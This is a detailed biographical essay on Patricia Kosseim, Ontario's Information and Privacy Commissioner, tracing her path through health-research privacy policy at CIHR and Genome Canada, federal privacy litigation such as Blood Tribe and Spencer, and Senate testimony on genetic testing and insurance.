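# Patricia Kosseim: career from health-research ethics and federal privacy law to Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner

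## Education, early legal practice and the sequence of posts

Patricia Kosseim is a Canadian lawyer who has been Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner since 1 July 2020. Her office, the IPC, oversees access to government records and the protection of personal information in the province's public and health sectors. Her first term lasted five years. In 2025 she was preparing for a second, according to Duball's *Kosseim reflects on state of play ahead of second Ontario IPC term* (2025). She was still in the post in 2026, when she set out a strategic plan to 2030, according to Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner highlights FIPPA, MFIPPA reforms in 2025 annual report*. Before her appointment, she had worked for about 25 years in law firms, at two national research funders and at the federal privacy regulator.

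### The laws and the two regulators

Canada has no single privacy law or regulator. In *Protecting Genetic Information in Health Research*, a speech to a data-protection forum, Kosseim (2007) counted 14 jurisdictions with some part in privacy and health care (one federal, the rest provincial and territorial). The two that matter for her career are the federal jurisdiction and Ontario.

Canada's Privacy Act governs how federal institutions handle personal information. The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which Parliament passed in 2000, governs how many private businesses collect, use and disclose it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) oversees both. For many purposes, PIPEDA does not apply where a province has a private-sector law that the federal government accepts as "substantially similar". *Privacy for Everyone*, the OPC's report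 on PIPEDA for 2011, has a chapter on such laws. British Columbia, for example, has its own private-sector act and its own commissioner to enforce it.

Several attempts to replace PIPEDA have failed. Bill C-27, the most recent one Duball described, died when a federal election cleared the legislative calendar. A newer bill, C-36, would move all responsibility for private-sector privacy from the OPC to a Digital Safety Commission. The former British Columbia commissioner criticized this change in a July 2026 Law Bytes interview, *David Loukidelis on Why Stripping Privacy Enforcement from Canada's Privacy Commissioner*. In late October 2026, the Canadian Privacy Law Blog, written by a practising privacy lawyer, still treated PIPEDA as the law in force and the OPC as the body that interprets it.

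Ontario's main statute is the Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA), which gives people a right to ask for provincial institutions' records and limits what those institutions may do with personal information. A companion act does the same for municipalities. The IPC oversees both, along with Ontario's health privacy law and the privacy part of its child and family services law. A complaint about an Ontario retailer losing its customer list would normally go to the OPC under PIPEDA, while the IPC handles cases where a provincial ministry loses a file of benefit claims or a hospital loses patient charts.

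Privacy and access to records have separate commissioners federally, but a single commissioner in Ontario. *Canada's privacy and information regulators collaborate to advance transparency, privacy and accountability* (2026), from the OPC, records a September 2026 meeting of provincial and territorial commissioners hosted jointly by their federal counterparts, Philippe Dufresne for privacy and Caroline Maynard for access. Kosseim's years at the OPC therefore prepared her more directly for the privacy half of her present job than for the access half, although her federal duties included the OPC's own handling of access requests.

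Both regulators are independent of the governments they oversee. Ontario's commissioner is an officer of the Legislature, which means that the elected assembly appoints her and she reports to it, not to the government of the day, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Ontario announces appointment of Information and Privacy Commissioner* (2020). The federal equivalent is an "agent of Parliament", the phrase Jennifer Stoddart, then Privacy Commissioner of Canada, used of her office before a House of Commons committee in early 2009. Kosseim worked for such an officer as a lawyer at the OPC, but did not become one herself until 2020.

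In September 2025, Kosseim and Dufresne signed a new memorandum on sharing information between their offices, replacing one from 2014, as Carolino reported in *Federal, Ontario privacy commissioners revise information-sharing agreement* (2025). Kosseim worked at the federal office when the 2014 agreement was made.

### Education

Kosseim finished a commerce degree at McGill University in Montreal in 1987. She then took a year out to travel and to work as a researcher at McGill's Centre for Medicine, Ethics and Law. In a profile that McGill Law published while she was in private practice, she credited that year with her decision to study law. People from different disciplines at the centre were working on questions of health, policy and ethics that she cared about. The lawyers' approach appealed to her most, and she found that "law would be the tool I would eventually choose". She entered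 the law faculty that September.

She told this story to her old faculty some three decades later, and such stories tend to grow neater with time, but her next steps fit it. She graduated in 1992 with degrees in both civil law, the code-based system that governs private disputes in Quebec, and common law, which the other provinces use. As a student she also did research at the faculty's Centre for Private and Comparative Law and served as vice-president for administration of the Law Students' Association. She then took a master's degree in medical law and ethics at King's College London, which she completed in 1994. That was a specialised choice for someone who already had a commerce degree and two law degrees, and it suggests that her work at the research centre influenced her.

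### Montreal practice and two bar admissions

Kosseim joined the Quebec bar (Barreau du Québec) in 1993. After her master's degree, she returned to Montreal and practised at Heenan Blaikie, a national law firm. Her official biographies don't name the firm, but Law Times' *Patricia Kosseim shares her priorities as the new information and privacy commissioner* does. She stayed for more than six years, according to a biography from about 2015 on the website of CanTechLaw, an association of technology lawyers.

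The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *About the Commissioner and the leadership team* lists her fields there as health law, civil litigation, human rights, privacy, and labour and employment. It names no cases or clients, so it is hard to judge how much of her time each field took. Privacy was probably not her main field. She began as a health lawyer, and told McGill Law that she had "inadvertently developed an expertise in privacy law" at her next employer, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), the main federal funder of health research, where she worked on the use of personal health data in large studies.

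Kosseim studied for and passed the Ontario bar examinations more than twenty years into her career. She lived in Ottawa and had remained a member of the Quebec bar throughout her federal posts there, but she needed an Ontario licence to return to private practice. She told McGill Law that she was a relatively "mature student" at the swearing-in, which she had thought of skipping. She was most likely admitted between 2018, when she joined Osler, Hoskin & Harcourt, and April 2020, when McGill Law added a note about her Ontario appointment to its profile of her, which was already online. She belongs to both bars today.

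### Dating the posts

Most of Kosseim's career ran in sequence from law firm to research funder to regulator to law firm to regulator. The published accounts misplace her work at Genome Canada, a national funder of genomics research. When Osler (2018) announced her arrival, it credited her with more than a decade at the OPC and said that "prior to that" she had worked at Genome Canada and CIHR. The Legislative Assembly of Ontario gave the same order when it announced her appointment two years later, as did the federal Panel on Research Ethics' *Former Panel Members*. That order is correct for CIHR but not for Genome Canada.

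Kosseim became General Counsel at the OPC in January 2005. That September, CIHR (2005) published privacy guidance for health researchers and listed her as chair of the advisory committee behind it, former acting director of the Ethics Office, and General Counsel at the OPC. In April 2007 she gave her speech on genetic information, which the OPC carried on its website. She later moved from the OPC to Genome Canada on a two-year Executive Interchange, an arrangement for lending staff between the federal government and outside bodies. In 2009, soon after the move, she helped to organise a conference on health-information privacy and chaired two of its sessions as Genome Canada's representative.

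Parliamentary transcripts support this sequence. When Stoddart appeared before the Commons committee on access to information, privacy and ethics in early 2009, she brought an *acting* general counsel, Lisa Campbell. (The transcript is from the session's fourth meeting; the twentieth took place on 11 May, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2009).) Kosseim was back by 28 October 2010, when she addressed the same committee on street-level imaging. Both her prepared text, *Appearance before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information* (Kosseim, 2010), and the transcript (House of Commons of Canada, 2010) identify her as the OPC's general counsel.

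The exact start and end dates of the Genome Canada posting are uncertain. If Kosseim served the full two years and was back by late October 2010, she must have left the OPC by late October 2008, which would be consistent with Campbell's acting role a few months later. But she may have come back early. An article on genomics and public policy (Kosseim and Chapman 2011, in *Science and Society*) appeared online on 12 May 2011 with Genome Canada as her affiliation, which could suggest a later return. The most likely explanation is publication delay, since authors often keep the affiliation under which they did the work.

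The official order, which puts Genome Canada before the OPC, is right only if her OPC service is counted from when she became Senior General Counsel and Director General, the title given in the later biographies. In October 2010 she was still General Counsel. But counting that way rules out "more than a decade" at the OPC, because less than seven and a half years passed between October 2010 and her arrival at Osler in March 2018. The decade works only if it includes the period before Genome Canada. McGill Law's figure of eleven years at the OPC fits the reconstructed dates well, since January 2005 to early 2018 is a little over thirteen years, less about two on loan. The biographies therefore seem to have merged two periods at the OPC into one and moved her time at Genome Canada, which fell between them, to before both. The error is harmless, but it hides the fact that she already had several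 years as a privacy regulator's lawyer when she took charge of Genome Canada's work on ethics and law.

Kosseim's later moves are easier to date. Osler announced her arrival on 1 March 2018, and the Cybersecurity Law Report confirms that she came directly from the OPC. She was still at Osler on 25 June 2020, when The Ottawa Hospital's *Patricia Kosseim* was last updated, and became commissioner on 1 July.

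| Post | Dates | Evidence for the dates | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, Heenan Blaikie, Montreal | About 1994 to about 2000 | Over six years in practice (CanTechLaw), starting after the master's degree (McGill Law) | Both ends |
| Ethics Office, CIHR; acting director | About 2000 to the turn of 2005 | Former acting director by September 2005 (CIHR); about five years in all | Start; when she became acting director |
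| General Counsel, OPC | January 2005 to 2008 or early 2009 | In post by September 2005 (CIHR); speech of April 2007 (Kosseim) | Departure |
| Chief officer for science and society, Genome Canada | From 2008 or 2009 to October 2010 at the latest | Title (Law Times); her part in the 2009 conference; back at the OPC on 28 October 2010 (Kosseim) | Both ends |
| General Counsel, later Senior General Counsel and Director General, OPC | By 28 October 2010 to early 2018 | Committee appearance (House of Commons of Canada); move to Osler (Osler) | Return; change of title; last day |
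| Counsel, Osler | March 2018 to June 2020 | Announcement of 1 March 2018 (Osler); still listed on 25 June 2020 (The Ottawa Hospital) | Last day |
| Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario | 1 July 2020 to the present | Appointment announced on 14 April 2020 (Legislative Assembly of Ontario); second term reported in 2025 (Duball) | Formal terms of the reappointment |

At the 2025 privacy symposium that Duball covered, Kosseim recommended this sort of route to privacy professionals. She told them not to fear a "non-linear path" or turn down an interesting post in another organisation or sector just because it wasn't a promotion.

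Alongside her salaried posts, Kosseim held other appointments, most of them in health and research. She taught part-time at the University of Ottawa's law faculty in 2013–14 and 2014–15. She joined The Ottawa Hospital's board of governors in 2013 and later chaired the board of its research institute. She served on the advisory committee for the National DNA Data Bank, by ministerial appointment, from 2014 to 2018. She has also been vice-chair of the research integrity committee of Quebec's public research funds and a member of the federal Panel on Research Ethics. Several of these appointments date from her years at the OPC and at Osler, when she no longer worked mainly in health.

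## Privacy rules for health research at CIHR and Genome Canada

At CIHR, Kosseim worked on a conflict between privacy law and medical research on whole populations. Privacy law generally requires consent for a new use of personal information. Researchers running a clinical trial can ask for consent when they meet participants, but those who study whole populations rarely meet the people they study. They work from hospital records, doctors' billing claims, prescription data and death registers, which other people compiled for treatment or payment, often many years earlier. Asking for consent to this "secondary use" can be impossible or can distort the results.

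CIHR's *Secondary Use of Personal Information in Health Research* (2002), a collection of 19 real studies, has examples of both. In Nova Scotia, researchers wanted to know whether people who had not taken part in a provincial health survey differed from those who had. They compared the two groups' doctor visits, hospital stays and prescriptions, and worked out correction factors for the survey. They could hardly have asked for consent first, since many of the missing people were missing because the survey team had failed to reach them. Another team tested whether reminder letters would bring in women who seldom had Pap tests. A doctor's letter asking for consent would have acted as a reminder too, and the researchers could not have told which letter had worked. (The reminders made no difference.)

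Asking for consent can also put privacy at risk. In a Quebec tuberculosis study, the health department gave researchers test results with each patient's age, sex and area of residence, but no names. To ask for consent, the researchers would have needed names and addresses that they had no other use for.

CIHR wrote that cost, practical difficulty and biased findings did not in themselves justify using data without consent. Someone still had to weigh the lost benefits of the research against the risk to privacy. The collection is best read as a careful statement of the researchers' side, because CIHR funded this kind of research and a working group of health researchers prepared the cases. The group did discuss each case with volunteers who had expertise in law, ethics and policy.

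Kosseim's earliest known work on the problem is *A compendium of Canadian legislation respecting the protection of personal information* (Kosseim, 2000), a 102-page survey of the relevant statutes that she edited and annotated. It came out in April 2000, two months before Parliament created CIHR, so she probably started it while the agency was still taking over from the Medical Research Council. CIHR concluded from it that the laws were so many and so complex that Canada needed a harmonised framework.

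### The 2001 proposal for regulations under PIPEDA

PIPEDA already had an exception for research. According to *Population Biobanking in Canada* (Sheremeta, 2003), an organisation could use or disclose personal information without consent if the research needed the information, consent was "impracticable", the organisation kept the information confidential, and it informed the Privacy Commissioner beforehand. The Act was due to apply to personal health information from 1 January 2002, at first only in federally regulated businesses and in disclosures across borders, and much more widely from 2004.

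A month before the first date, CIHR asked for regulations to settle what the exception meant. CIHR's *Recommendations for the Interpretation and Application of the Personal Information Protection* (2001) has 16 signatories: the president, the scientific directors of the 13 institutes, and, from the Ethics Office, director Thérèse Leroux and Kosseim, then Senior Policy Advisor. It followed two years of work, including a workshop, two rounds of consultation and a legal analysis. Kosseim probably did much of the legal work, given her training and her compendium, but CIHR did not credit individual sections to anyone.

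CIHR wanted regulations because they are legally binding. Without them, researchers would have to wait for the Privacy Commissioner and the courts to settle what each term meant case by case, and CIHR feared that important studies would stall. It also wanted a model for the provinces that were about to write their own laws. In the accompanying legal analysis, CIHR (2001) argued that the federal cabinet had broad discretion to make regulations to carry out the Act's purposes. But regulations have to stay within the wording of the Act, and CIHR conceded that they were a "less than ideal" solution.

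PIPEDA protects information about "an identifiable individual". CIHR proposed treating information as identifiable if it identified someone directly or indirectly, or if someone could use a "reasonably foreseeable method" to identify a person by manipulating it or linking it with other accessible information. For example, a hospital might remove the names from its discharge records and give a researcher the dates, diagnoses and postal codes. Under this proposal, PIPEDA would still apply if the researcher could foreseeably recover names by matching these details with death notices, but not if the hospital actually knew that the researcher could make no such match.

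The proposed test considered only the circumstances on the day of collection, use or disclosure, so a method invented later would not count. A 2009 paper for the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, whose author thanked Kosseim for her comments, said the linkable records most research needs are so detailed that making them effectively anonymous is virtually impossible. If so, most such data would count as identifiable under CIHR's test, and researchers would still have to rely on the consent exception.

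The second term was "commercial activities". PIPEDA's privacy rules apply to information that organisations handle in the course of such activities. Under CIHR's "primary aim" test, an activity would be commercial only if its main aim was financial gain for the personal benefit of the organisation's members, rather than cost recovery or a charitable, scientific or health purpose. The Act would then cover a firm that sold patient data for profit, but not a university laboratory that charged a drug company the cost of a study. CIHR also wanted "scholarly research" to include studies funded jointly by public and private sources, as long as the researchers meant to publish and had any ethics approval that current standards required. Both proposals favoured researchers, since they would have kept some industry-funded work out of the Act altogether and brought more of it within the exception.

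For "impracticable", CIHR listed eight factors, which appear in the table below. It set no threshold and gave the factors no order of importance.

The cabinet appears never to have made these regulations. Justice Canada's official text of the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), as of January 2026, lists regulations under the Act, including rules on security breaches and on electronic alternatives under the labour code, but no regulation on health research is known. Consistent with this, CIHR was still explaining impracticability to researchers through voluntary guidance in 2005.

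### The eight factors and the lymphoma study

One of CIHR's 19 cases shows how the factors might apply. Between 1993 and 1998, Cancer Care Ontario, the provincial cancer agency, and partners in Sweden, the Netherlands and Iowa studied people who had survived non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, for at least two years. They wanted to learn how often these patients developed a second cancer and whether the treatment had caused it. The agency used its registry to find about 2,100 Ontario patients diagnosed between 1965 and 1980. Its staff linked hospital, biopsy and death records to find the second cancers. Two technicians then copied treatment details from selected patients' charts, leaving out the names.

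CIHR reported that the patients' risk of a second cancer stayed high for up to two decades. Bladder cancer was much more likely at higher doses of cyclophosphamide, a common chemotherapy drug, which gave doctors a reason to keep the dose as low as possible. By the time of the study, about 75% of the patients had died, leaving roughly 525 alive.

| Factor in the 2001 proposal | Facts of the lymphoma study | Case for dispensing with consent |
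|---|---|---|
| Size of the population | About 2,100 patients, against 25,000 or more in some other CIHR cases | Weak |
| Share likely to have moved or died | About 75% dead; diagnoses 13 to 33 years old | Strong |
| Risk of biased results | Only survivors could answer, in a study of a potentially fatal outcome | Strong |
| New privacy risk from adding names back | The registry already held the names, and staff used them to link records | Weak |
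| Harm from making contact | Letters would have gone to cancer survivors or bereaved families | Plausible, but CIHR gave no evidence |
| No continuing relationship | The agency's own centres had treated many of the patients, often decades earlier | Moderate |
| Difficulty of reaching people by public notice | Notices could reach survivors only | Moderate |
| Undue hardship from the cost | CIHR gave no estimate | Unknown |

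The strongest argument against requiring consent is that it would have biased the results. Patients who had died of a leukaemia brought on by treatment could not sign a consent form, so a study of consenting survivors would have made the treatment look safer than it was. CIHR concluded that with a consent requirement the study "could not possibly have been carried out". That is plainly true for the patients who had died, but less clear for the survivors. The researchers could have written to the 525 or so survivors and asked an ethics board to waive consent for everyone else, an option CIHR did not discuss. The bias would then have depended on how many survivors refused or could not be found.

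For a study of some 25,000 women with breast implants, the ethics boards accepted that seeking each woman's consent was impracticable, because early pilot work had found that three-quarters of the women were no longer at their recorded addresses. But the boards recommended publicity, a toll-free line and a chance to opt out. About 20 women asked the researchers to remove their records. CIHR reported this as less than one in 1,000, though the figure is a poor guide to how many would have objected if they had known about the study.

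The lymphoma study is an imperfect example of PIPEDA's exception because Ontario's Cancer Act already allowed the agency to use its registry for research without patients' consent. A public cancer agency would probably also have passed CIHR's "primary aim" test and so fallen outside PIPEDA. The study better illustrates why a legislature might not require consent than how to apply the eight factors.

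### The 2005 Best Practices

After a workshop in November 2002 called for practical guidance, CIHR set up a Privacy Advisory Committee in June 2003. Kosseim chaired it, and by April 2004 she was acting director of the Ethics Office. The members had agreed that the office should chair the committee as a facilitator, so her task was to help others agree on a text. She was one of the contributors to the guidance, which appeared in September 2005, after she had moved to the OPC.

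The committee included David Loukidelis, then British Columbia's privacy commissioner, and Debra Grant of the IPC. According to CIHR, researchers, patient advocates, ethics board members and a senior Statistics Canada official also sat on it, and all of them spoke for themselves rather than their employers.

The committee's draft, CIHR's *Guidelines for Protecting Privacy and Confidentiality in the Design, Conduct and Evaluation* (2004), went out for comment that spring. CIHR's *Report on 2004 Consultation Feedback* (2005) lists about 200 invited organisations and close to 70 written submissions. About 90 people attended three workshops, one of them co-funded by Kosseim's former firm, Heenan Blaikie, and 36 members of the public took part in two separate discussion sessions.

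Respondents disagreed about the main question, sometimes within the same interest group. Many thought the draft was too lenient and wanted consent for health research with few or no exceptions, and a narrower definition of "impracticable". Others thought it was too restrictive and wanted CIHR to acknowledge more openly that an ethics board could waive consent for studies using anonymised or administrative data. The members of the public generally supported health research, but many had not known that researchers used government databases. Many were also uneasy about researchers searching health records for potential participants before the record holder had asked the patients.

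The final *Best Practices for Protecting Privacy in Health Research* kept the draft's structure of ten "elements". In order, CIHR asked researchers to:

1. define the research objectives and justify the data they need;
2. limit the personal data they collect;
3. determine whether they need consent;
4. manage and document consent;
5. inform prospective participants;
6. recruit them appropriately;
7. safeguard the data;
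8. control access and disclosure;
9. set reasonable limits on how long they keep data;
10. be accountable and open about how they manage it.

The second element divides identifiability into four levels, from records with names to records that cannot identify anyone. CIHR gave examples of how researchers could use less identifiable data. A full Canadian postal code covers about 15 households on average, while its first three characters cover about 7,000, so a researcher who needs only a patient's general area should ask for just those three characters.

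The third element, on consent, had to fit within a binding policy. The Tri-Council Policy Statement is the ethics code for research that CIHR and its two sister agencies fund, and funded researchers must follow it. It already let a research ethics board, the committee that approves studies involving people or their data, waive consent if the board made five findings:

- the study posed no more than minimal risk;
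- the waiver was unlikely to harm the subjects' rights or welfare;
- the research was not practicable without it;
- subjects would receive further information afterwards where possible and appropriate;
- the waiver did not involve a therapeutic intervention.

For secondary use, CIHR expanded the first three findings into seven considerations. The board should ask whether the study needs the personal data, whether the likely benefits outweigh a minimal risk of harm, and whether seeking consent would be inappropriate or impracticable. It should consider what a reasonable person would expect, and respect any objection someone has already made. It should take account of the views of affected groups, such as Aboriginal communities, and any further legal requirements. The researcher should have a plan for telling the public about the study.

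The 2005 scheme keeps most of the eight factors from 2001 but applies them more strictly. A large population or a high death rate, which had been one factor to consider, now made consent impracticable only if it led to a risk of bias or a cost so heavy "that the research could not be done". The earlier standard had been "undue hardship on the organization", which an expensive consent process might have met. CIHR moved two other factors, the harm that contact might cause and the privacy risk of adding names back, into a separate category of cases where asking for consent is inappropriate. The lymphoma study would still qualify because of the bias, but its numbers alone would now be a weak justification.

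This let researchers keep the waiver, with reasons for it that they could put to a board, and gave those who wanted more protection a demanding test of hardship and several conditions unrelated to convenience. The text also addresses the public's worry about recruitment. CIHR preferred the holder of the records to identify eligible patients and contact them first, although a board could let researchers see minimal data where this was impracticable. In response to practical requests, CIHR added extracts from the Tri-Council policy, tables of privacy laws and references to the 19 case studies. It turned down some requests for wider coverage, and left public health surveillance and purely industry-funded research outside the guidance.

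Respondents had also disagreed about enforcement. Some wanted rules with "teeth", while others thought researchers would accept the guidance more readily if it began as voluntary. CIHR made it voluntary at first. According to CIHR, the committee recommended revising the guidance within two years and expected it to become a condition of CIHR funding after that. The committee also wanted the panel in charge of the Tri-Council policy to consider the guidance for all three agencies, once its treatment of social science had been strengthened.

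It is unclear whether any of this happened. CIHR's *Privacy Best Practices (PBPs)* describes an initial implementation phase under the Ethics Office, and CIHR worked with two national research-ethics bodies to put the guidance into use. It is hard to say how often ethics boards relied on it. Under the 2005 version, researchers could ignore the guidance without breaking a funding rule, as long as their studies complied with the law and the Tri-Council policy.

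Kosseim returned to secondary use after leaving CIHR. The 2004 draft had predicted that electronic health records would become a rich source for research, on terms that governments were still working out. In *Policy by Procrastination*, an article in the second volume of McGill's journal of law and health, Kosseim and Brady criticised Canada for designing its record systems for patient care alone and putting off the question of research. They argued that the longer Canada waited, the more complex research access would become and the harder the policy problem would be to solve. The argument fits her work at CIHR, where she had spent years on the consequences of databases whose makers had not planned for research.

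### Biobanks and Genome Canada

Sheremeta defined a biobank as a collection of physical specimens that can yield DNA, data derived from DNA, or both. Secondary use is a harder problem with biobanks because donors cannot know what researchers will use their samples to study in twenty years, and because the findings may also concern donors' relatives.

In February 2003, while she was at CIHR, Kosseim gave a talk called "Biobanks, Research and Privacy: Overview of Canadian Legislation" at a Genome Canada symposium in Montreal. Sheremeta based a report to the Canadian Biotechnology Advisory Committee that September on the talk and three commissioned papers. Mylène Deschênes, who later worked with Kosseim on the Best Practices, wrote one of the papers with Geneviève Cardinal.

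Sheremeta found no coherent legal framework for biobanks in Canada. Federal law covered trade and provincial law covered health, and a national biobank would be neither clearly public nor clearly private. She thought Canada might need a law specifically for biobanks. It is unclear how much of this came from Kosseim, because Sheremeta did not separate what she took from the talk from her other material.

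DNA Sciences, a California company, had recruited more than 10,000 volunteers for its "Gene Trust" with a promise never to sell information that identified them. In May 2003, facing bankruptcy, it agreed to sell another firm nearly all its assets, including the donors' samples and the computer systems that held their identities. Sheremeta suggested that a Canadian biobank could guard against such a sale by holding its collection in a legal trust for the participants.

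The Best Practices covered information from blood and tissue but not the storage and use of the material itself. The committee recommended a separate policy for that.

About five years after the talk, Kosseim went to Genome Canada on loan and took charge of its work on GE3LS, the organisation's name for research on the ethical, environmental, economic, legal and social aspects of genomics. Little of what she did there is on record beyond her part in the 2009 privacy conference and her article with Chapman.

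## Federal privacy counsel, then private practice at Osler

By the end of her time at the OPC, Kosseim was running a good part of the office as well as being its senior lawyer. The Legislative Assembly of Ontario lists her responsibilities as legal services, litigation, policy, parliamentary affairs, relations with provincial and foreign regulators, research, technology analysis, and requests for the OPC's own records. A single subject could involve most of these. On genetic testing, the OPC commissioned studies, published a policy statement and then defended it before a Senate committee.

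She probably didn't have all of these duties from the start. In 2013 her unit was the Legal Services, Policy and Research Branch, and a separate Technology Analysis Branch published the OPC's paper on what an internet address can reveal. By March 2017, when the Senate of Canada recorded her title at a hearing, her branch also included technology analysis.

The Privacy Commissioner, Jennifer Stoddart and then Daniel Therrien from 2014, held the legal powers and made the regulator's decisions. The OPC went to court and made recommendations to Parliament in the commissioner's name, and Kosseim advised on those positions and helped present them. Lawyers' advice is normally confidential, so her influence on any particular decision is hard to trace. Court files and committee transcripts are the best sources on her work.

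### Blood Tribe and solicitor-client privilege

When Kosseim arrived in January 2005, the OPC was already in court with the Blood Tribe Department of Health, the health department of a First Nation in Alberta. The department had dismissed an employee, Annette Soup, and refused her request for her personnel file. She suspected it had relied on inaccurate or improperly obtained information about her and complained to the OPC. The department gave the OPC her file but held back some correspondence with its lawyers, claiming solicitor-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential. The commissioner ordered it to produce those documents.

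The courts had to decide whether PIPEDA allowed such an order. The OPC relied on section 12 of the Act, which let the commissioner compel evidence as a superior court can and receive evidence whether or not a court would admit it. Judges sometimes read documents to decide whether a claim of privilege over them is sound, and the OPC wanted the commissioner to be able to do the same.

The Federal Court agreed in March 2005, but the Federal Court of Appeal reversed its decision in October 2006. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada said the reversal had weakened the commissioner's power to investigate and that an appeal was necessary on legal and practical grounds. The docket for the Supreme Court of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada v. Blood Tribe Department of Health* lists Kosseim and Steven Welchner, who had his own practice in Ottawa, as the commissioner's lawyers. Nine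 outside parties intervened, including the IPC, which Kosseim now leads.

On 17 July 2008 the court unanimously dismissed the OPC's appeal and ordered the commissioner to pay costs. York University's *Solicitor-Client Privilege Trumps the Privacy Commissioner in Canada v. Blood Tribe* (2008) sets out the reasoning of Justice Ian Binnie, who wrote for the court. He held that privilege is so important to the legal system that general wording about producing documents does not override it, and that a power to "receive and accept" evidence does not include a power to demand it. He also rejected the comparison with judges, because a judge may read a privileged document as part of deciding a dispute over legal rights, whereas the commissioner investigates complaints but does not decide them.

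The OPC's claim was also broad. According to Binnie, the commissioner wanted to see the documents only because the employer had said they existed. She had not argued that this investigation needed them, so the same reasoning would have given her routine access whenever anyone claimed privilege. A narrower claim might have seemed more reasonable, but the wording of section 12 would still have been an obstacle.

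After the ruling, an organisation could refuse to show the commissioner a document by claiming privilege, and only a court could test the claim. The Federal Court of Appeal had pointed out, in a passage reproduced on privacylawyer.ca (2006), that she could apply to the Federal Court over a disputed claim, but that is a slower and more expensive way to settle a complaint about a personnel file. York University's commentator approved of protecting privilege but thought the court had gone further than it needed to, and might have weakened the commissioner's authority more generally by stressing that she was only an administrative investigator.

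### Spencer and internet subscribers

The OPC did better in *R. v. Spencer*, a criminal case in which it intervened. A Saskatoon police officer used publicly available software to look for people sharing child pornography through LimeWire, a file-sharing program. He found a computer with a large collection in its shared folder. He could see its IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, but not who was using it or where. The police wrote to the internet provider, Shaw, which gave them the customer's name, address and telephone number without a court order. The customer was Matthew Spencer's sister, and he lived with her. Police then got a warrant, searched the home and found about 50 images and two videos on Spencer's computer.

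The main privacy question was whether asking Shaw for the customer's details was a search under section 8 of the Charter, which protects against unreasonable search and seizure. If so, the police needed legal authority. The prosecution relied partly on a provision of PIPEDA that lets a company disclose personal information without consent to a government body that has "identified its lawful authority" to obtain it.

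*Factum of the Intervener, Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, the written argument of the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), lists Kosseim as counsel with her OPC colleagues Daniel Caron and Sarah Speevak, and with Mahmud Jamal of Osler. It argued that the provision protected companies from liability when they made a permitted disclosure, but gave the police no new powers. The police needed authority from another source, it argued, because otherwise they could create it simply by asking, and could get medical or financial records the same way. It also argued that the prosecution's reading would make pointless the separate part of PIPEDA that allows disclosure to comply with a warrant or court order.

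The court's conclusions in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Spencer* (2014) were close to the OPC's on nearly every point.

| Issue | The OPC's argument | The court's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of PIPEDA on privacy | A law meant to protect privacy should not reduce what people can expect | Agreed; the disclosure provision does not count against an expectation of privacy |
| Police authority | A written request is not "lawful authority" | Agreed; police could ask, but could not compel Shaw to answer |
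| Importance of a name and address | They are a "gateway" to a person's online activity | Agreed in substance, with more emphasis on anonymity |
| Shaw's contract terms | Standard terms deserve little or no weight | Terms can be relevant; these ones supported an expectation of privacy |
| Seriousness of the crime | Relevant to whether to admit the evidence, not to whether a search took place | Agreed, and admitted the evidence partly for this reason |

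This doesn't show that the OPC persuaded the judges, because Spencer's own lawyers also argued that the request was a search, and two civil-liberties groups intervened. It is also unclear how much of the OPC's argument was Kosseim's. A letter in the Supreme Court of Canada file suggests that Caron, not Kosseim, spoke for the commissioner at the hearing in December 2013.

Spencer himself lost. The court held that the police search was unlawful, but that the police had reasonably believed they were acting within the law. Given that belief and the gravity of the charges, the court found that excluding the evidence would harm the justice system's reputation more than admitting it. His conviction for possession stood, and he faced a new trial on the charge of making the material available.

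According to LexBlog (2014), the ruling effectively ended the police practice of getting customers' details from internet providers by informal request, without a warrant. Police could still get these details without a warrant in an emergency or under a reasonable law that authorised the search.

### Genetic tests and insurance

Kosseim's work on genetic testing drew on her background in health research. In July 2014 the OPC published a statement on life and health insurers, which already had a voluntary policy of not requiring applicants to take genetic tests. The OPC asked insurers to also stop requesting the results of tests people had already taken, until the industry could show that the results were "demonstrably necessary and effective".

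Insurers replied that September with a code that promised consumers better information but preserved insurers' right to ask for existing genetic test results. Their main argument was fairness, since an insurance contract depends on good faith and an applicant who knows about a serious genetic risk has an advantage over an insurer who doesn't. They feared that such applicants would buy a lot of cover and drive up premiums for everyone else.

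A week later, on 2 October 2014, Kosseim appeared with Therrien before a Senate committee studying Bill S-201, which would have barred companies from requiring a genetic test or its results as a condition of a contract. Therrien gave the opening statement, and Kosseim answered several of the harder questions, according to the Senate of Canada's *Proceedings of the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights* (2014).

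She based her case on how little most genetic tests can predict. A few diseases come from a single gene, and for some of those a positive result means the illness is close to certain. Most common diseases depend on many things, including diet and other habits, so an insurer can learn very little from one genetic marker. Kosseim pointed out that the testing company 23andMe was selling tests for 108 conditions for $199. She said insurers might be able to justify asking about a few of them, but certainly not all 108. Her colleagues put the number of conditions with accurate predictive tests at between six and thirteen.

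One senator asked what would happen to an applicant who hid a result. Kosseim said she was no expert in insurance law, but that someone who withheld information when asked could lose the policy. The OPC wanted insurers not to ask, in which case the applicant would have no duty to disclose. This would not address the insurers' complaint, since the applicant would still know more than the company.

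Senator Raynell Andreychuk asked why the OPC objected to genetic results but not to other medical tests that could reveal similar risks. Kosseim replied that doctors usually interpret other tests and put them in the patient's record, while people can buy genetic tests online or take them as part of research, with nobody to explain the results. She added that the OPC was not objecting to insurers' access to medical records.

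That concession meant the OPC's request to insurers might have done little for some of the patients with most to lose, because results from a hospital clinic would normally go into a medical record. The next witness, Dr. Ronald Cohn of Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, described a 12-year-old girl who might have either of two dangerous conditions that need very different treatments. Her family had put off a genetic test for more than six months after her father realised that a positive result could prevent him from getting life insurance. More than a third of the 330 families his hospital had invited to join a free genome study had refused because they feared discrimination.

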